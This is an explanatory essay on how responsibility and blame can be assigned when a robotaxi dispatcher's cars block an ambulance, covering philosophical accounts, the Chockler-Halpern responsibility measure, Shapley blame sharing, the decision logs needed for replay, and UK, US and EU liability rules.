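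*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap combines two problems that should be separated: epistemic gaps, which concern knowledge, and misalignments of control. The distinction is useful for fleets because better logging would solve only the first problem. If the company deleted its records, for example, someone may be responsible without anyone being able to show it. Logging wouldn't help if the person in charge of the dispatcher couldn't stop it.

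### Many hands

In a large organisation, many people can contribute to a harm even though no single contribution seems serious enough to justify blame. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. In the ambulance case, an engineer left emergency access out of the dispatcher's objective, a manager hired too few assistants for concert nights, and a clerk assumed that another team was entering closures. Each can truthfully say that the ambulance would have got through if someone else had done better.

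*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a chain of command normally limits this problem in human organisations because it determines who is ultimately responsible. The paper argues that systems of several AI agents lack such a chain. A robotaxi company does have one, so it can name a person who answers for the whole dispatcher, including the parts other teams supply. Naming someone helps only if that person can also delay a release or demand more staff.

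Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. If three companies had each sent one car into the street, none of them could have kept it clear by holding back its own car. Jiang and Naumov (2025) examine such group decisions in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. They start from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, which in this example leaves nobody responsible. Someone has higher-order responsibility if they could have prevented this gap in responsibility. Here that might be the city, if it could have set a joint limit for the street.

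### Blame on the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

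The remote assistant who finally answered is in that position. Her name is on the late reply, and she may have been the only person who dealt with the three cars that evening. But suppose the request waited in the queue for nine minutes before it reached her, and she answered it in one. An instant reply would have saved the ambulance one minute out of eight. The manager who decided how many assistants to employ had much more influence over the delay.

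Blame for a crash can fall unevenly. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US investigators named her inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of test drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

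Vasquez could have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. The assistant who told the Waymo car in Austin that the school bus wasn't active also made a mistake. To judge whether an operator is getting a fair share of the blame or serving as a crumple zone, an investigator can ask how much the outcome would have changed if the operator had performed perfectly with the time and information available.

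In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a man brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits him from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver couldn't have prevented the collision even by braking.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control that don't require a person to approve each action. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

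Engineers can test tracking by changing a morally important fact and checking whether the plan changes. In the ambulance case, they could rerun the dispatcher with an ambulance due in the street. If the dispatcher still sends the three cars there, it fails the test. A dispatcher whose objective and constraints leave out emergency access would fail every time, however closely people watched it.

Tracing requires the person named as in charge on the organisation chart to know how the dispatcher works, for instance that it scores cars separately and depends on staff to enter closures.

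| Situation at the company | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher keeps emergency routes clear, and a manager understands its limits | Met | Met |
| The dispatcher keeps emergency routes clear, but nobody left at the company understands how | Met | Not met |
| A manager knows that the dispatcher ignores ambulances and runs it anyway | Not met | Met |
| The dispatcher ignores ambulances, and nobody has noticed | Not met | Not met |

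The manager in the third row is the easiest to blame. The fourth row looks most like a responsibility gap, but the company created it by running software that nobody there understood. The conditions don't specify how much a manager has to understand. No manager can know every learned value, but it is clearly not enough to know only that the software "optimises dispatch".

### Degree of responsibility

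Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give causal responsibility a number. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. With a result of 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters scores 1.

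In the ambulance case, any one of the three stopped cars alone would have blocked the street. Removing one car wouldn't have helped unless the other two had also been gone, so k is 2 and each car scores 1/3. The command placed all three, and without it the street would have been clear, so the command scores 1.

| Cause | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each stopped car | 2 | 1/3 |
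| The command that sent all three | 0 | 1 |
| The failure to enter the closure | 0 | 1 |
| The late answers from remote assistance | 0 | 1 |

An investigator who examined only the cars would find three weak causes and might miss the strong one. A score of 1 means only that the outcome depended on that cause. The scores aren't shares of a whole, since the four rows already add up to 4.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the number to measure how well a system tolerates faults, because a part that scores 1 has no backup. In the street, redundancy works against the ambulance, because a crew could tow away two of the cars and the third would still be in the way.

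The result depends on how the investigator describes the events. The ambulance came from behind, so only the last car stopped it. In a model that includes this fact, the two cars in front score 0. The last car scores 1 if the model allows the hypothetical case in which the others stand in the road without blocking the ambulance, and 1/3 if it doesn't. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in an example in which two children throw stones at a bottle and one stone arrives first.

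The measure leaves out several things that matter for moral and legal responsibility:

- Knowledge: the number is the same whether or not anyone could have foreseen the delay.
- Intentions and alternatives: an operator who deliberately blocked the street would score the same as one who made a mistake.
- Size: if one person puts 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another 100, and it collapses under anything over 999, each scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weights to correct this.
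- Company: the only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 result.

Chockler and Halpern deal with knowledge through a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considered possible before acting. If the manager on duty approved the concert plan believing that the chance of holding up an ambulance was 1 in 1,000, her degree of blame is 0.001. If she had read the closure notice, she would have put the chance at 1 in 20, and her degree of blame would be 0.05, fifty times as high. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a person should have known.

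There is some evidence that the measure matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged how responsible individual players were for a group's result in a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the answers better than two simpler ones. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also discusses a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since people more readily name an unusual event as a cause. People would probably mention the missing closure before the roadworks, although the delay depended on both.

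Kiener would object to reading a score of a third as reduced responsibility. He holds that someone whose act was enough to cause a harm is fully responsible for it, however many others did the same. If the three cars had arrived together from three companies, he would hold each company responsible for the whole delay. The score is more useful for finding which decision mattered than for dividing up blame.

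### Sharing blame between parts of a system

The late answers and the command get the same score, although the company may want to know which to fix first. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares ways to divide blame when several agents make a series of decisions. It starts with the difference between the actual result and the best possible one, which is eight minutes in the ambulance case.

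Dispatch and remote assistance can be treated as two agents, either of which could have avoided the whole eight-minute delay by acting ideally. The simplest method blames each agent for as much of the delay as it could have avoided by itself. Each therefore gets eight minutes of blame, for a total of 16, which is twice the actual delay.

The Shapley value, a standard tool for sharing costs, avoids this. It averages the improvement from fixing an agent first and from fixing it after the others. Fixing dispatch first saves eight minutes and fixing it second saves none, so dispatch gets four minutes, and so does assistance.

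But the Shapley value can penalise an improvement. Suppose a new dispatch rule shortens the delay to seven minutes but puts the cars where even ideal assistance would take five minutes too long to free them.

| Dispatch rule | Delay | Simple method: dispatch | Simple method: assistance | Shapley: dispatch | Shapley: assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| New | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

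The dispatch team improved the result, but its share of blame rose from four to six, so a team that wanted to avoid blame would keep the old rule. The simple method doesn't have this fault, but it assigns no blame when only a joint change would have helped. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids overblaming and doesn't penalise improvements, but it assigns too little blame in total.

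Their rule for incomplete records, named after the jurist William Blackstone, is that an agent must not get more blame just because the investigator doesn't know exactly how the agents behaved. In their simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less reliable when information about the agents' behavior was uncertain. The rule protects individuals, but it would also benefit a company that kept poor records. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) continues research on these questions.

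### Records needed to replay a decision

All these methods depend on knowing what the orchestrator did and what it could have done instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions, depending on how the designers set up the logs. Investigators would need seven kinds of record to replay the command in the ambulance case.

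| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Fleet state | Where the cars were, and whether the software had the closure |
| Model version | Which learned values were in use at that moment |
| Candidate assignments | Whether the dispatcher considered other waiting places |
| Scores | By how much the street beat the alternatives |
| Constraints | Whether a cap or an emergency-access rule was active |
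| Random seed | Which random choices the software made |
| Human actions | Who changed a setting, saw a warning or answered a request, and when |

If the dispatcher keeps learning, the company has to save the learned values themselves, not just a version number. A rerun of RL-RH-PP with a different seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices, could rank the robots differently. Even the same seed may not reproduce the plan if the planner searches until its time runs out, because a faster computer gets further in the same time. The company should therefore also save the plan that the software chose.

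Storage is a weak excuse for not keeping these records. A dispatcher matching 1,000 cars with 100 requests computes 100,000 scores per batch. At eight bytes per score and one batch every two seconds, that is about 35 gigabytes a day before compression, so a single 20-terabyte disk could hold more than a year of scores.

The records also have to be connected. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows which program carried out an action but not which one started the task. In a fleet, such a log would show that car 3 entered the street, but not that the same command had sent cars 1 and 2. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain behind the action.

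A replay becomes most useful when investigators change one thing at a time. These results are invented, but a real dispatcher could produce them.

| Replay | Where the cars go |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | All three to the narrow street, as recorded |
| Closure entered | All three elsewhere |
| Learned value of the street replaced by the district's average | All three elsewhere |
| Cap of one car | One to the narrow street, two elsewhere |

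The third replay would justify calling this partly a failure of the learned planner, because the command depended on a learned value. The second replay shows that it was also a failure to enter data. The cap wouldn't have helped the ambulance, since one car can block the street.

### What replay cannot establish

A replay shows how the software arrived at a command from the information it had, but not whether that information was true. If a street was closed but the log doesn't record the closure, investigators have to find that out from another source.

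A replay also can't prove what would have happened on the road. If the cars had gone to another street, they might have blocked a different ambulance. Investigators can simulate the rest of the evening, but the result depends on assumptions about traffic and drivers. A replay also doesn't explain why the model learned such a high value for the street. To find that out, investigators would need the training data and possibly a new training run.

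A log can show that a warning appeared on the manager's screen at 9:04, but not whether she understood it or had the authority to act. If the dispatcher did exactly what its objective rewarded, someone still has to judge whether that objective was acceptable.

### Who pays

The patient's claim would follow a different route in each legal system.

| Law | Who pays | What the patient has to prove |
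|---|---|---|
| UK scheme for automated vehicles | The vehicle's insurer, at least at first | A self-driving vehicle caused an accident that harmed her |
| US negligence | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and harm |
| US product liability | The maker or seller | A defect, causation and harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including a software maker | A defect, causation and harm, with some help from presumptions |

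**United Kingdom.** The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 amends, makes the insurer pay when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. This works well for victims such as pedestrians hit by a robotaxi, because they don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

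It fits the ambulance case badly because no vehicle hit the patient, and a court might not regard a blocked street as an accident. She would then probably have to sue the company for negligence. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal accepted that a late ambulance can cause a compensable injury, and held the London ambulance service liable after an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman with asthma. But the service owed her a duty because it had accepted the emergency call, and a robotaxi company has made no such commitment to a patient whose ambulance its vehicles block.

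In the United States, negligence is mainly a matter of state law. The patient would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, acted unreasonably, and injured her as a result. After the San Francisco blackout, a robotaxi company could hardly argue that a blocked ambulance was unforeseeable.

A test from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm times its size. If checking closures for this street would cost $2,000 a year, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $5 million injury, the expected harm is $5,000 a year. That is more than the cost of checking, so failing to check is negligent under this test.

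In some states, a victim can win a product liability claim without proving careless conduct, but many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A dispatcher with an emergency-access rule could be that alternative. Whether software counts as a product is still unsettled, and a company that runs its own dispatcher may argue that it sells rides, which are a service.

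Chockler and Halpern note that American law doesn't always reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury. California makes each defendant liable for all the economic losses, but only for its own share of non-economic losses such as pain. Suppose a jury awards the patient $900,000 for medical costs and $600,000 for pain, and finds the company 60 per cent at fault and a bankrupt mapping contractor 40 per cent. The company pays the full $900,000 plus $360,000 for pain.

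US claimants can demand a company's internal records before trial through a process called discovery. If the company loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, federal courts can order measures to offset the harm to the other side's case. Courts must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before they can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company.

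**European Union.** The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial software update can make an old product count as new. The new directive expressly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It covers injury, some property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The patient could claim for her disability, but a concert-goer who missed a train because of the blockage could not claim for that.

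The patient still has to prove that the dispatcher was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The evidence rules in Articles 9 and 10 help her in several ways:

- Disclosure: once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company, at her request, to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
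- Presumed defect: the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Presumed causation: if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes the link.
- Excessive difficulty: if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

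The company can rebut each presumption, so the rules ease the burden of proof without reversing it. Courts can also require the company to present complex evidence in an easily understandable form, so handing over 35 gigabytes of raw scores might not be enough.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has. If it never saved the scores, the first presumption may not apply, and the patient would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. A separate duty to keep dispatch records would close that loophole.

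Her claim could fail on medical causation in any of these systems. Suppose an eight-minute delay raises the risk of permanent disability for such patients from 20 to 30 per cent. Of every 30 patients disabled after such a delay, 20 would have been disabled anyway, so the chance that the delay caused her disability is one third. Chockler and Halpern use the same calculation for a man who catches a cold after his neighbour sprays insecticide. A court that had only these figures and required causation to be more likely than not would reject her claim, even if the company had clearly been negligent. Under the EU rules, the court might presume causation, but the company could use the same figures to rebut the presumption. Some US states compensate people for a lost chance of recovery, mostly in medical malpractice cases. A court that took this approach here might award her a third of her losses.
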